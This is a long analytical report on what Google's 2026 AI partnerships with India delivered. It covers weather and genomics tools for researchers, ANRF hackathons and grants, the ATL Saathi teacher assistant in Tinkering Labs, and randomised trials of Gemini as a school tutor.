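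Open Climate Fix had a wind forecast for India, Quartz Wind, before it worked with Google. Quartz Wind uses weather forecasts to predict how much electricity wind farms will generate, and Google's WeatherNext models give it another source of those forecasts. Open Climate Fix's *AI-Based Weather Forecasting is Enabling the Renewable Energy Transition* reports that one WeatherNext model predicts up to 15 days ahead and outperformed the best comparable system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

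The 8% figure comes from a test on historical wind generation data, in which Open Climate Fix (2026) added WeatherNext to Quartz Wind for Indian state grid operators. Open Climate Fix did not name the error measure or say how many operators the test included. "Up to" means 8% was the best result, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

The error most likely fell by up to 8% of its earlier size. Open Climate Fix's code page for its Indian forecasts, *india forecast app*, lists a wind error of about 7.15% of maximum generation. If the WeatherNext test started from a similar error, an improvement of eight percentage points would have put the error below zero, which is impossible. An 8% relative cut would lower it to about 6.6%. For a group of wind farms with a maximum output of 1,000 megawatts, the typical error would fall from about 72 to 66 megawatts. This improvement is modest but could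 still save money every day.

In January 2026 Open Climate Fix wrote that it was moving the improved forecast into live use, but a search found no published results since then, so it is not known whether the gain has held in operation. Live forecasts can do worse than tests on past data, for example when measurements arrive late. Open Climate Fix reports that its wind forecast has cut penalties for users in India by an average of 13%, but that figure is for the forecast already in use and does not measure what WeatherNext added.

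### The monsoon forecasts of 2025

The best example of outside testing before use is NeuralGCM, an open-source Google weather model that the February announcement does not mention. In 2025 the Indian government sent forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers, who need to know when steady rain will begin before they plant. The forecasts used NeuralGCM together with AI systems from the European weather centre, according to an article by Hudson.

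Researchers outside Google first compared the available models. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) evaluates how well six of them predict the local start of the monsoon, which forecasters have struggled to predict for at least 150 years. The comparison included only models that were open-source or had public data, and this kind of check is much harder when a company keeps its weather model closed. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) write in *Decision-oriented benchmarking of AI weather models for subseasonal monsoon onset forecasts* that their benchmark guided the choice of models for the farmers' forecasts.

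### Access for Indian users

The table gives the terms for the main models. The entries for Earth AI's own models are based on Bell and colleagues' October 2025 paper, and Google may have widened access since then.

| Model | Who in India can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth Foundations | Users of Google Earth Engine | Yearly embeddings, ready for analysis |
| Population Dynamics Foundations | Google's research partners | Embeddings outside the US shared for public health research |
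| Earth AI agent | Researchers, under the February promise | *Not stated* |
| ALU and AMED | Developers whom Google approves | Free API with a usage quota |
| WeatherNext | Open Climate Fix, for its wind forecasts | *Not stated* for other users |
| NeuralGCM | Anyone | Open-source |

To use the farm API, a developer sets up a Google Cloud project, fills in a request form and waits for Google to grant a quota. The API supplies field outlines and crop predictions but not the satellite images behind them, so users need images from another source to check a result. People who only want to see field boundaries in India can turn on a Google Earth layer that also gives basic details about each field.

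The farm API was already free and AlphaEarth's embeddings were already in Earth Engine before the ANRF partnership. The partnership could add more by giving Indian researchers the population embeddings for India and an agent they can test on Indian floods and cyclones.

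## What reached Indian researchers by December 2026

By the start of December 2026, scientists in India could use AlphaGenome for free in non-commercial research and apply for access to Co-Scientist. Both were also open to researchers in other countries. A limited search found no hackathon, mentoring scheme or special access that Google and ANRF had set up together, although some may exist. During the year, Google started several other projects with Indian institutes and companies, and ANRF ran an AI hackathon with different partners.

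| Month in 2026 | Event | Partners in India | Relation to the ANRF promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to April | AISEHack, a hackathon on floods and air pollution | ANRF, IBM, IIT Delhi | ANRF's own contest |
| May | Google announces access to Co-Scientist for individual researchers | None | General access |
| June to July | HACK CORE, a hackathon on farming | ANNAM.AI, Syngenta | Separate |
| July | AI Research Foundations course | *Not known* | Resembles the promised training |
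| September | AlphaGenome Atlas | None | General access |
| September | Climate accelerator | Four start-ups | Separate |
| October | Results of the Google.org science challenge | None | Separate |
| October | Sorghum atlas and research fellowship | ICRISAT | Separate |

### Access to the three tools

Hassabis and colleagues wrote in February that researchers and engineers in India would "be able to use" Google's tools. Google kept much of that promise, taken literally, through releases that were not specific to India. Indian geneticists could already download AlphaGenome's weights in January. In September they gained access to the atlas of precomputed predictions, which is free for academics everywhere, according to *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease* (Constantin, 2026). Indian researchers request access to Co-Scientist through the same form as everyone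 else.

Access to Earth AI is the least clear of the three. Some of its models were open to Indian users before February, but a search found no notice that Indian researchers can now use the Gemini agent or the population data for India.

The February post also described a partnership with ANRF to help scientists adopt these models, which suggests more than general access. That could mean reserved places on Co-Scientist, larger usage quotas or a help desk for ANRF's grant holders, but no public record of any of these was found.

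Organisers of a national hackathon have to advertise it to attract entrants, so the lack of any public notice is fairly good evidence that Google and ANRF had not held a large one together by December. For mentoring and extra access, the lack of notices is weaker evidence, because ANRF could offer both to its grant holders by email without announcing them. Google also set no deadlines, so work that had not begun by December was not late.

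The clearest sign of the partnership on ANRF's side is that Google is now a partner in its mission on AI for Science and Engineering. ANRF's *Call for Pre-Proposals* (2025) did not name Google, but the company has since joined the mission's biology programme, quite possibly as a result of the February agreement. That programme covers drug discovery, computational biology and vaccines, so AlphaGenome suits it well. ANRF does not list Google in the programme on the Earth, atmosphere and oceans, where Earth AI would be most useful.

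ANRF does not explain what Google contributes. Google could be helping to choose projects, lending experts or offering its models, or it may have done little so far.

Under the mission's rules, every project must include at least one outside partner, such as a company, hospital, non-profit or foreign institution. A foreign company can take part and supply data or infrastructure, and one of its technical staff can join as an "Honorary PI", a collaborator who neither leads the project nor receives ANRF money. A Google DeepMind scientist could therefore mentor an Indian team for three years, the longest a project may last, which would be far more than a workshop. ANRF's open-source rule would still apply to the team's work.

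### Two hackathons

ANRF held a national AI hackathon within weeks of Google's promise to support such events, but its partners were IBM and IIT Delhi. ANRF's *AISEHack* (2026) describes it as part of the mission's contests track. Entrants competed online from 1 to 15 March, and the best teams met in early April for a 48-hour final at the International Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) in Hyderabad. IBM set a challenge on detecting floods from satellite data, and IIT Delhi set one on forecasting air pollution.

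More than 2,000 people took part and over 200 reached the final, according to IIIT Hyderabad's *AISEhack-2026* (2026). Two undergraduates from the host institute came second in the flood contest with a system that finds flooded areas in satellite images. So the organisers reached some of the students and early-career researchers whom Google also wanted to help. The prizes were small. ANRF's *AISEHack · Edition 1* (2026) lists a total of Rs 700,000 (roughly $8,000) for two contests with more than 50 finalist teams.

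Google is not listed among the organisers, even though flood detection is close to what Earth AI does. The online round took place on Kaggle, Google's data-science contest site, but many organisations with no other tie to Google use Kaggle, so this hardly counts as Google supporting the event. ANRF presumably chose its partners before February, since the contest opened only 11 days after the announcement. The label "Edition 1" suggests that more editions will follow, and Google could join one.

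Google supported another Indian hackathon in the summer, with the agricultural company Syngenta and ANNAM.AI, a government-backed centre for AI in farming at IIT Ropar in Punjab. Vishnukumar (2026) reported on 29 June, in *IIT Ropar’s ANNAM.AI, Syngenta and Google launch HACK CORE 2026*, that applications were open until 21 July to students, researchers, start-ups and developers across India.

This comes closest to the promised "hackathons and community contests", and the people invited are much the same, but it is probably separate work. ANNAM.AI belongs to the education ministry, which has its own links with Google. Google.org announced funding for the government's AI centres, including one for farming, two months before the ANRF partnership.

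### Training and mentorship

In July Google began offering AI Research Foundations in India, a course on how modern AI models work and how to build them. Like the training promised in February, it is meant for people who want to learn AI research. It is unclear whether ANRF is involved or how many Indians have taken the course.

A general course on how language models are trained also helps scientists only a little with interpreting AlphaGenome's scores or deciding which of Co-Scientist's ideas to test. They would learn more from working with someone who has used the tool on a similar problem, but no record turned up of Google mentoring Indian scientists in this way under the partnership.

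A Google DeepMind employee spoke at a workshop on AI for science in Bengaluru on 5 February, 13 days before the partnership was announced. Over 80 people from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) attended, according to IISc's *AI4Science Workshop* (2026). One aim of the workshop was to explore working with industry, so it may have helped lead to the partnership, but it was not a result of it.

### The Google.org science challenge

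The $30 million for the science challenge was the largest sum in the February announcement, but no Indian institution won any of it. The total had grown to $36 million by the time Johnson announced the results on 14 October. Google.org's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with the power of AI* lists the 17 projects.

| Location of lead institution | Projects |
|---|---|
| United States | 8 |
| Europe, including Britain | 3 |
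| Africa | 2 |
| Australia, Canada, Chile and Singapore | 1 each |

Hassabis and colleagues presented the challenge as support for science "at a global level", and Google neither promised money to India nor reserved any for a particular country. Applications were open from 19 February to 1 May, according to GEO AquaWatch's *Google.org Impact Challenge* (2026). Academic institutions, non-profits and social enterprises could apply, according to the application form, *Google.org Impact Challenge*, so Indian universities were eligible on the same terms as others.

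Google.org does not list the total number of applicants or the number from India on its results page, so readers cannot tell whether Indian teams did badly or hardly applied. Chance could also explain why no Indian team won. If Indian teams had submitted 5% of the proposals and every proposal had been equally likely to win, the chance of no Indian winner among 17 would be 0.95^17, or about 42%. If they had submitted 10%, the chance would be about 17%.

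The list also shows only the leading institutions, so Indian scientists may be working on some of the projects as collaborators.

The awards average about $2.1 million, though Google.org does not publish the individual sums. The normal maximum for an ANRF mission grant is higher, at about $3.4 million, so an Indian team that missed out could seek as much money at home. Google's winners also get six months of free help from its employees and credits for its cloud computing service. ANRF is less likely to be able to match the help from Google's engineers.

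The subjects were broad enough to suit many Indian laboratories. Nine projects are in health and eight in climate resilience, which Google.org took to include nuclear fusion and sodium-ion batteries. The University of Cape Town is mapping variation among Africans in genes that affect how the body breaks down drugs. An Indian group could have proposed similar work, since many genetic variants are found mainly in India.

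Indian scientists may still benefit from the results. The National University of Singapore is building models to predict how genetic variants affect splicing across whole populations, so that researchers need fewer experiments. The Allen Institute, an American research centre, plans to share every model, DNA sequence and result from its work on brain cells. These benefits are years away and would reach Indian laboratories in the same way as laboratories in any other country.

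### Four start-ups in the climate accelerator

On 14 September Google chose four Indian companies for the first Google DeepMind Accelerator: AI for the Planet, out of 16 organisations from the Asia-Pacific region. Business Standard's *Google picks 4 Indian startups for inaugural DeepMind AI accelerator* (2026) describes what they do:

- Terrastack combines satellite and crop data to give small farmers information about their plots.
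- Varaha Climate checks farming and carbon-removal projects from the air and from space so that farmers can earn carbon credits.
- Farmers for Forests uses drones to measure the carbon and wildlife on small farms where trees grow among the crops.
- Climitra Carbon verifies the removal of invasive plants, which are then turned into biochar, a form of charcoal that stores carbon.

For three months, the companies get Google's AI tools, technical support and expert mentoring. Google promised this kind of help in February, and here it has a clear length and named recipients. However, the recipients are companies that Google selected for their climate work, and Business Standard does not mention ANRF. At least one of them, Terrastack, already used Google's farm models.

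The accelerator was due to run until about mid-December, so it was too early to judge its results. Even after it ended, it would be hard to tell what it had added, because companies good enough to be selected might have grown anyway.

On the same day, Google announced that it would invite research and innovation proposals through Manthan, an Indian government website that connects researchers with companies. The invitation could matter more to university scientists than the accelerator. The office of the Principal Scientific Adviser set up Manthan, and the adviser also chairs ANRF's executive council, so the two schemes could easily be joined. But Business Standard gives no budget, subject list or closing date, and the invitation may be unrelated to the February partnership.

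### The sorghum atlas at ICRISAT

The most specific new commitment to a research institute came on 15 October, when Google DeepMind and Google.org agreed to work with the Hyderabad-based International Crops Research Institute for the Semi-Arid Tropics (ICRISAT) on a genetic atlas of sorghum. Sorghum is a cereal that grows well in hot, dry places and feeds many people in India and Africa.

Plant breeders cross different varieties and grow the offspring to see which do best, a process that can take a decade. The atlas is meant to help them pick promising combinations earlier. It will be open to breeders and researchers worldwide, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind ties up with ICRISAT to develop plant genome atlas* (2026). AlphaGenome accepts only human and mouse DNA, so the project presumably needs a model trained on plants, but the article does not name one or give a budget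 or completion date for the atlas.

Google DeepMind will also support a three-year postdoctoral fellowship at ICRISAT. The researcher will help develop tools for mapping the genomes of other crops, including chickpea, groundnut and pigeon pea. These Indian staples receive far less attention from large seed companies than maize or soybeans. Three years is long enough to become expert in the methods and teach them to colleagues, but the fellowship may train only one person.

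ICRISAT is an international organisation that serves dry regions on several continents, so this is better described as a global project based in India than as support for Indian universities. ANRF does not appear in the report, although its current call includes a challenge on using AI to speed up crop breeding. Google and ANRF could combine the project with this challenge, for example by letting ANRF's grant holders add Indian sorghum varieties to the atlas.

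Google also said in October that it was widening access to its AI models for farming for developers, start-ups and researchers. This helps researchers with tools, but the models were not part of the ANRF offer in February, and some Indian organisations were already using them.

### ANRF's own AI programmes

ANRF's mission is likely to matter more to most Indian scientists than anything Google has delivered under the partnership, because it pays for staff, data and computing. But each project needs at least two Indian institutions eligible for funding as well as the outside partner, and the team must include an AI researcher. ANRF also gives low priority to proposals that rely only on methods from before 2020. A small university with no AI specialist would have to find a stronger partner before applying, whereas any academic with an internet connection can look up a mutation in the AlphaGenome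 Atlas.

The current call includes 12 specific challenges alongside its open programmes. Several overlap with Google's work in India, including forecasts of wind and solar power for the electricity grid. India is paying its own scientists to build open models in fields where Google offers ready-made ones. This may duplicate some effort, but it gives India alternatives if Google changes its prices or terms.

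Another of the challenges offers grants for independent tests of AI systems' performance, cost and efficiency. If its detailed rules allow, an Indian team could use a grant to test AlphaGenome on Indian genetic variants or Earth AI on floods in India. The results would help scientists decide whether to adopt Google's tools, and ANRF could pay for the tests without Google's money.

ANRF is also developing SARAL AI, a system that turns research papers into material the public can understand. Construction World's *ANRF Advances SARAL AI And MAHA Programmes To Broaden Research Outreach* (2026) reports that the science minister reviewed ANRF's progress and plans on 13 April. The plan includes podcasts and short videos in 18 Indian languages, according to EconoTimes' *India’s ANRF Chief Highlights Deep Science at the World Summit* (2026). SARAL AI explains finished research rather than helping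 scientists make discoveries, which is the main purpose of Google's three tools. Neither article mentions Google as a partner.

Little has been published about what ANRF's own AI grants have achieved, either. The current call excludes anyone who already leads a project from the previous one, which implies that ANRF has awarded some grants. But an undated page from Venture Center, a business incubator that supports the mission, lists the projects only as "Coming Soon". In October ANRF's chief executive spoke of more than 100 projects, but EconoTimes notes that the original news report did not explain which projects he meant. Since so little has been published about ANRF's main AI programme, the lack of news about its work with Google is less surprising.

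## Gemini in the Atal Tinkering Labs and other Indian schools

Google's 2026 work with schools is better documented publicly than its work with ANRF. In July it launched a 100-school pilot of ATL Saathi, a Gemini-based assistant for the teachers who run Tinkering Labs. Researchers have also been testing Gemini as a tutor in maths and science lessons at a group of schools in Lucknow, northern India. By December neither project had produced published figures on how much Indian pupils learned.

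### The labs and their expansion

The Atal Innovation Mission, a programme of the government think tank NITI Aayog, has funded Tinkering Labs since 2016. A lab is usually a room where pupils in classes 6 to 12, aged roughly 11 to 18, build things with electronic kits, sensors, robot parts, 3D printers and hand tools. Schools apply for a lab, and successful applicants have received up to Rs 20 lakh (two million rupees, about $30,000 at 2016 exchange rates) to equip the room and run it for several years.

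According to the Press Information Bureau's *From Classrooms to Creation Labs* (2025), there were 10,000 labs in October 2025, and more than 11 million pupils were "actively engaged" in them. That is about 1,100 pupils per lab, which is hard to believe if they are all regular users. In 2022-23, the roughly 430 schools that gave enrolment figures to a government-commissioned evaluation averaged about 370 pupils enrolled in the lab, out of about 860 in the relevant classes. At that rate, 10,000 labs would have 3.7 million pupils. The official total may include everyone who could use a lab, or everyone who has used one since 2016.

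The government plans to open another 50,000 labs in government schools over five years, which would make the network six times as large. Careers360 reports proposed spending of Rs 500 crore on the labs in 2025-26 and Rs 3,200 crore (about $360 million) in 2026-27. At the old rate of Rs 20 lakh per lab, the 2026-27 amount would pay for 16,000 labs. Each new lab also needs at least one teacher who can run it, which is already a problem at existing labs.

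### What evaluations say about use and training

The most detailed evidence comes from Athena Infonomics' *Assessment of Atal Tinkering Labs*, which the Atal Innovation Mission commissioned in 2023. The consultancy picked 500 schools that had received money for a lab by March 2020 and visited them. Fifteen had no lab. The consultancy added eight more schools and studied 493 working labs, mainly by interviewing principals and the teachers in charge.

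| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Labs with a teacher in charge | 98% |
| Labs whose teacher in charge has no other teaching duties | 21% |
| Labs with only one teacher involved | 53% |
| Teachers in charge who had received lab training | 61% |
| Labs with a fixed place in the school timetable | 55% |
| Pupils in classes 6 to 12 enrolled in the lab | 43% |
| Labs displaying fewer than four of eight recommended safety items | 23% |

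Most teachers in charge of a lab also taught ordinary classes, and they spent only 28% of their school time on the lab. About a quarter of schools paid them an allowance for the extra work. Pupils had an average of two lab sessions a week, each a little under 50 minutes. In many schools without a fixed timetable, pupils used the lab during breaks, after school or at weekends.

Teacher training was patchy too. A fifth of the schools that had sent teachers on a course complained that it was too far away, and almost as many found the topics difficult. Most of the teachers in charge had a science degree, but only 5% had studied electronics and 4% engineering.

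The evaluation's evidence is weaker on what pupils gained. Staff in 69% of schools told the consultants that more pupils had gone on to study science since the lab opened. Athena Infonomics did not compare these schools with similar ones that had no lab, so the increase might have happened without the labs.

Capgemini, an IT services company, published a more favourable assessment of a training project for teachers in 120 labs, which ran from December 2019 to December 2024. The share of teachers who felt confident with the technology rose from 60% to 93%. But the assessors probably questioned only 15 teachers and 27 pupils, because all the percentages for teachers correspond to whole numbers out of 15 and all those for pupils to whole numbers out of 27. If so, the number of confident teachers rose from nine to 14. Some respondents also reported broken laptops, missing tools and slow repairs.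 Teachers mentioned internet problems as well, which matter for ATL Saathi because it is a web application.

Other training has continued. In 2025, over 200 lab teachers in the southern state of Tamil Nadu attended week-long camps on Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, with more than eight hours of teaching a day (Atal Innovation Mission's *Atal Tinkering Labs Newsletter* (2025)). Such camps give teachers practice with real components but are hard to repeat for 10,000 labs. The government also offers a self-paced course called Unbox Tinkering. A minister told parliament that he knew of no staff shortage in the labs, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Has 127 Atal Tinkering Labs, Centre Says No Shortage*. That is consistent with the finding that nearly every lab has a teacher in charge, but it doesn't show whether those teachers have enough time and training.

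### From three promises to one pilot

On 14 July, *Empowering India's next generation of innovators with ATL Saathi* (Ajjarapu and Dhar, 2026) repeated Google's three February promises for schools and announced a tool that mainly addresses the promise about teachers' work.

| February promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Robotics and coding in local curricula | No curriculum change found; ATL Saathi supports the labs' existing modules |
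| Gemini in teachers' work | ATL Saathi pilot announced for 100 schools |
| Guarded assistant for pupils | No launch found |

A hundred schools is about 1% of the network. If the pilot labs are of average size, they have around 37,000 enrolled pupils, who would benefit only through their teachers. Some coverage made the launch sound much bigger. Sify, an Indian technology company with a news site, wrote that Google's free tools could change every classroom. The name is also easy to confuse with ATL Sarthi, a separate government scheme that groups nearby labs and connects them with local institutions for mentoring. IANS's *NITI Aayog launches ATL Sarthi, Mentor India Academy to deepen school‑level innovation* reports that the scheme launched for 379 labs in Telangana in April 2026.

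Google developed ATL Saathi with the Atal Innovation Mission. The mission's director, Deepak Bagla, said the tool would give teachers knowledge and simpler resources so they could concentrate on their pupils. It is a sensible response to the shortage of trained teachers, because a teacher who missed the camp in Tamil Nadu can at least use it to ask a question on the day of the lesson.

### A lesson with ATL Saathi

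The lesson below is invented, but it uses only functions that Ajjarapu and Dhar describe. A physics teacher who runs the lab in her spare periods has never wired a sensor, but she has to teach a class 8 group about sensors next week.

She first opens the module on the subject. ATL Saathi gives her a short summary, an infographic, a video overview and a quiz. Google has prepared these for 12 core modules of the labs' curriculum, to replace longer training videos. The original course material is in NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions using a chosen set of documents.

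The teacher then asks for project ideas. For 10 of the modules, the assistant can propose several projects that suit the pupils' age and the curriculum. She might choose a light that turns on when a room gets dark. Google calls this approach "push" mentoring because the ideas come from the teacher's side.

One group of pupils wants to make something else, a device that waters a plant when the soil is dry. This is "pull" mentoring, in which the pupils bring the problem. The teacher describes their idea to ATL Saathi, which runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and gets step-by-step assembly instructions, a wiring diagram and safety precautions. She passes these on and supervises while the pupils connect a moisture sensor and a small pump to an Arduino board.

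She can do all this in any of eight languages, and the assistant replies and produces material in the same language. Ajjarapu and Dhar do not list the eight. India's constitution recognises 22 languages, so many teachers may still have to work in a second one. Google has not published a comparison of how good the instructions are in each language, and a small mistake in translating a technical term could matter a great deal in a wiring guide.

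### When an instruction is wrong

Language models sometimes give wrong answers that sound certain, and in a workshop the consequences depend on the mistake. If pupils follow ATL Saathi's instructions and attach the moisture sensor to the wrong pin, the device will simply not work, and finding the fault could be a good exercise.

Other mistakes cost money. An output pin on an Arduino Uno can safely supply about 20 milliamps, but even a small pump usually needs more than 100. In a correct circuit, the board controls a transistor or relay, which switches the pump's separate power supply. A diagram that connects the pump straight to the pin looks simpler but could destroy the board. The most serious mistakes could injure someone, for example if pupils short-circuit a lithium battery or work with mains electricity.

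The teacher is the main safeguard, since ATL Saathi gives its instructions to her, not the pupils. An electronics teacher would probably spot the missing transistor, but few lab teachers have studied electronics, which is why they use the assistant. The same model produces the diagram and the printed safety precautions, so the precautions could contain the same misunderstanding.

Ajjarapu and Dhar do not give an error rate, say whether an engineer checks the diagrams or explain how a teacher can report a mistake. Google may well have arrangements for all of this. The suggested projects would be easiest to check, because Google could prepare a few hundred in advance and have people build them. Pupils' own ideas are much harder to check because nobody can predict them. For those, the assistant could require low voltages and alert the teacher when a design needs an expert.

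Google says it hopes teachers in the pilot will report less administrative work, greater efficiency and more confidence in helping pupils. Those reports would be useful, but a teacher can feel more confident while following bad instructions. Counting working projects, faulty diagrams and damaged parts would be more informative. Thousands of labs are still outside the pilot, so Google and the Atal Innovation Mission could easily compare the 100 pilot schools with similar ones. Ajjarapu and Dhar do not mention such a comparison, and no results from the pilot were found.

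### The pupils' assistant

In February, Google had described the pupils' assistant as based on national curriculum standards. Ajjarapu and Dhar did not give a date for it, and no later announcement turned up. By December, pupils had received nothing from this headline promise that they could use in the labs. Google has also discussed a curriculum-based Gemini with the British government.

Starting with teachers is defensible because an adult can filter out poor answers, and Google says it prefers a teacher-led approach. But the pilot will not show whether an assistant is safe for a 12-year-old, because teachers ask different questions from children and have less reason to use it to avoid schoolwork. An assistant for pupils also has to help without doing the work for them. Google's existing Guided Learning feature is designed to do this by responding with questions, hints and small steps instead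 of a direct answer. The Lucknow trial tests this feature.

### The maths trial in Lucknow

Fab AI, an organisation that studies AI in education, designed a randomised trial with Google DeepMind at City Montessori School, a network of schools in Lucknow. Valdes Aspillaga (2025) registered the trial plan in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Mathematics* six days before the lessons were due to begin on 30 October 2025.

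The researchers planned to include about 4,150 pupils in grades 8 and 9, mostly aged 13 to 15, from 100 classes at seven of the schools. A computer randomly assigned half the classes to use Gemini on laptops in four or five of their nine weekly maths lessons for about eight weeks. The other half had their usual lessons. All pupils were to take a maths test at the beginning and end.

Classes were randomly assigned to use Gemini, so a clear difference in the final scores would be good evidence that Gemini caused it. The same teachers taught both groups, so a few excellent teachers could not explain the result. But teachers might have used ideas from the Gemini lessons in their other classes, which would make the measured effect too small. Field workers also came every day to help with lessons and keep the laptops charged, support that few Tinkering Labs could expect.

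The researchers calculated that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.206 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread, and a gain of this size would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about 58th out of 100, counting from the bottom. The trial could easily miss a smaller benefit.

Google's *Powering India's Next Generation with the Science of Learning* (2026) reported an early finding on 28 January 2026, more than three weeks before the lessons were due to end. Under the heading "Proof from the classroom", it reported that in nearly three-quarters of conversations, pupils had tried to develop their understanding instead of just asking for an answer.

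That figure describes what pupils asked for, not whether they got good explanations or did better in the test. It also can't be compared with the classes without Gemini, which had no conversations to analyse. A high share of thoughtful questions is partly a result of the set-up, because Guided Learning is designed to steer pupils away from quick answers and a teacher was in the room. Google did not explain how it classified the conversations, and counting conversations instead of pupils gives more weight to those who chat most.

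The figure still has some value, since a tutor that pupils use only to copy answers is unlikely to teach them much. But the trial's main measure is the maths test, and Google gave no scores. City Montessori School's *Prof. Geeta Gandhi Kingdon, Manager, CMS, at the AI for Learning Forum* says AI tutors can help pupils understand concepts and apply what they learn, but it gives no scores either. The trial's registry entry still listed no results in October 2026.

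The researchers have probably analysed at least some of the scores. *Pre-Analysis Plan*, by Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman, describes a second trial at the same schools. Its figure for how much scores differ between classes, 0.241, comes from an earlier trial there, presumably the maths one. The researchers had assumed 0.18 when they planned the maths trial. Bigger differences between classes make an effect harder to detect, so if their other assumptions were right, the maths trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations or more.

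### Trials of AI tutoring that measured learning

The closest evidence comes from Sierra Leone, where Google and Fab AI tested Guided Learning in a very similar way. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. Teachers in the Gemini group were asked to use Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks. The trial covered 12 schools in Port Loko District (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*).

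Pupils in the Gemini classes gained an extra 0.258 standard deviations in maths, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. This average includes pupils who hardly used the tool. The gain is substantial for eight weeks, but the estimate is imprecise, since the reported p-value of 0.029 implies that the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.03 and 0.49 standard deviations. Google helped run the test of its own product, although the researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

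The Lucknow result could be quite different from the one in Sierra Leone. Pupils in Lucknow may already have better teaching and more access to computers, which would leave Gemini less to add. But they may also find the technology easier to use. The Sierra Leone result makes a benefit in Lucknow more likely, but it can't replace the missing Lucknow scores.

Research in Turkey shows why the design of an AI tutor matters. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand secondary school pupils practised maths problems. One group could use an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. A second group could use a version that was told to give hints instead of solutions and was given teachers' notes on each problem and common mistakes. A third group worked without AI.

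During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the guarded version scored 127% higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, probably because they had relied on the chatbot for answers. Pupils who had used the guarded version did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

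This is a strong argument for the guarded assistant Google promised, and for testing it. The group with the best practice scores learned no more than pupils with a textbook, so a company that measured only how well pupils did while using its product would have reached the wrong conclusion.

Eedi, which makes tools for learning maths, ran a British trial of LearnLM with Google DeepMind in the summer of 2025. LearnLM is a version of Gemini that Google trained for teaching. The 165 pupils chatted either with a human tutor or with LearnLM, and a tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before sending it. The tutors approved about three quarters of these messages with little or no change. Pupils who had worked with LearnLM succeeded on new problems in the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone.

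Eedi calls the study exploratory, and the sample was too small to show whether LearnLM is better than a human tutor. Expert tutors also supervised LearnLM during the study. ATL Saathi teachers have a similar job, but they often know less about the subject than the Eedi tutors knew about maths. Eedi has since begun a larger trial with 1,525 pupils in 10 schools over 12 weeks (Eedi's *Launched*).

*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Science* (Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026) describes the second, larger Lucknow trial, which covers physics and chemistry and involves about 9,000 pupils in 240 classes at 16 schools. Pupils in the Gemini classes use Gemini for two 35-minute lessons a week, about a third of their science teaching, for 13 weeks. The trial should be able to detect an effect of 0.144 standard deviations, so it could find a modest benefit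 that the maths trial would miss.

The researchers registered this trial in August 2026, four months after lessons began, which is less reassuring than registering it beforehand. However, they committed to finalising their analysis plan before seeing the test data. Lessons were due to finish in September and the study in February 2027. Three of the schools did not have enough computers to give Gemini to half their classes, which suggests that equipment would be a much bigger obstacle in ordinary government schools.

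| Trial | Pupils | AI tutor | Compared with | Result on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Nearly 1,000 in all groups | Ordinary GPT-4 chatbot | No AI | 17% lower |
| Turkey | Nearly 1,000 in all groups | Guarded GPT-4 tutor | No AI | No clear difference |
| Britain, 2025 | 165 | LearnLM, checked by tutors | Human tutors alone | 66.2% against 60.7% |
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 | Gemini Guided Learning | Usual lessons | 0.258 standard deviations higher |
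| Lucknow, maths | 4,150 planned | Gemini Guided Learning | Usual lessons | *Not published* |
| Lucknow, science | 9,000 planned | Gemini Guided Learning | Usual lessons | *Not published* |

None of these trials tested ATL Saathi or practical work with electronics. Researchers can easily mark answers to maths problems, but a good Tinkering Lab project may take weeks and have many possible solutions. An assistant that improves test scores might still do too much of the designing in a lab, where working out what to build is much of what pupils should learn.

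### Textbooks and teacher training

Google's textbook project could reach pupils sooner than the assistant for the labs. PM Publishers announced it for the 2026-27 school year in a December 2025 press release, which ThePrint carried as *PM Publishers Partners with Google to Transform 2 Million Textbooks*. When a pupil scans the code in a book and asks a question, the textbook assistant should use the book's content to give an answer that fits the curriculum, according to MyNation's *PM Publishers & Google Turn 2M Textbooks into Interactive AI Tutors*.

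Basing an assistant's answers on a textbook probably makes them more relevant. A pupil in class 7 is less likely to get a method from class 10, and a teacher can check the reply against the book. The answers can still be wrong, and the Turkish trial suggests that it matters more whether the assistant gives hints or solutions. Sanjay Jain, who heads Google's education business in India, said AI should spark curiosity and not just retrieve answers. It is unclear how strictly the textbook assistants withhold solutions.

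If two million books are printed, probably fewer than two million pupils will use the assistant, because opening it requires a phone or computer and many pupils will never scan the code. No figures on use were found, nor any trial comparing pupils who had the assistant with pupils who had only the book.

In January 2026, Google announced funding for a much larger project than the Tinkering Labs pilot, a Google.org grant of Rs 85 crore (nearly $10 million) to the non-profit Wadhwani AI for learning software that adapts to each pupil. The project aims to reach 75 million students and 1.8 million educators by December 2027. The grant comes to about 13 cents per student, so the project presumably depends on existing government systems to reach most of them.

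Google announced a free Gemini course for teachers in India in *New partnerships to support India’s educators and learners* (2026). School authorities in Maharashtra, Assam, Chhattisgarh, Ladakh and Punjab are partners, and the course will be available in six Indian languages (Free Press Journal's *Google Partners With Governments, UNICEF For AI Education Push In India* (2026)). The course could help lab teachers write better questions for ATL Saathi, but it would not teach them to recognise an unsafe circuit.

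### Indian rules on children's data

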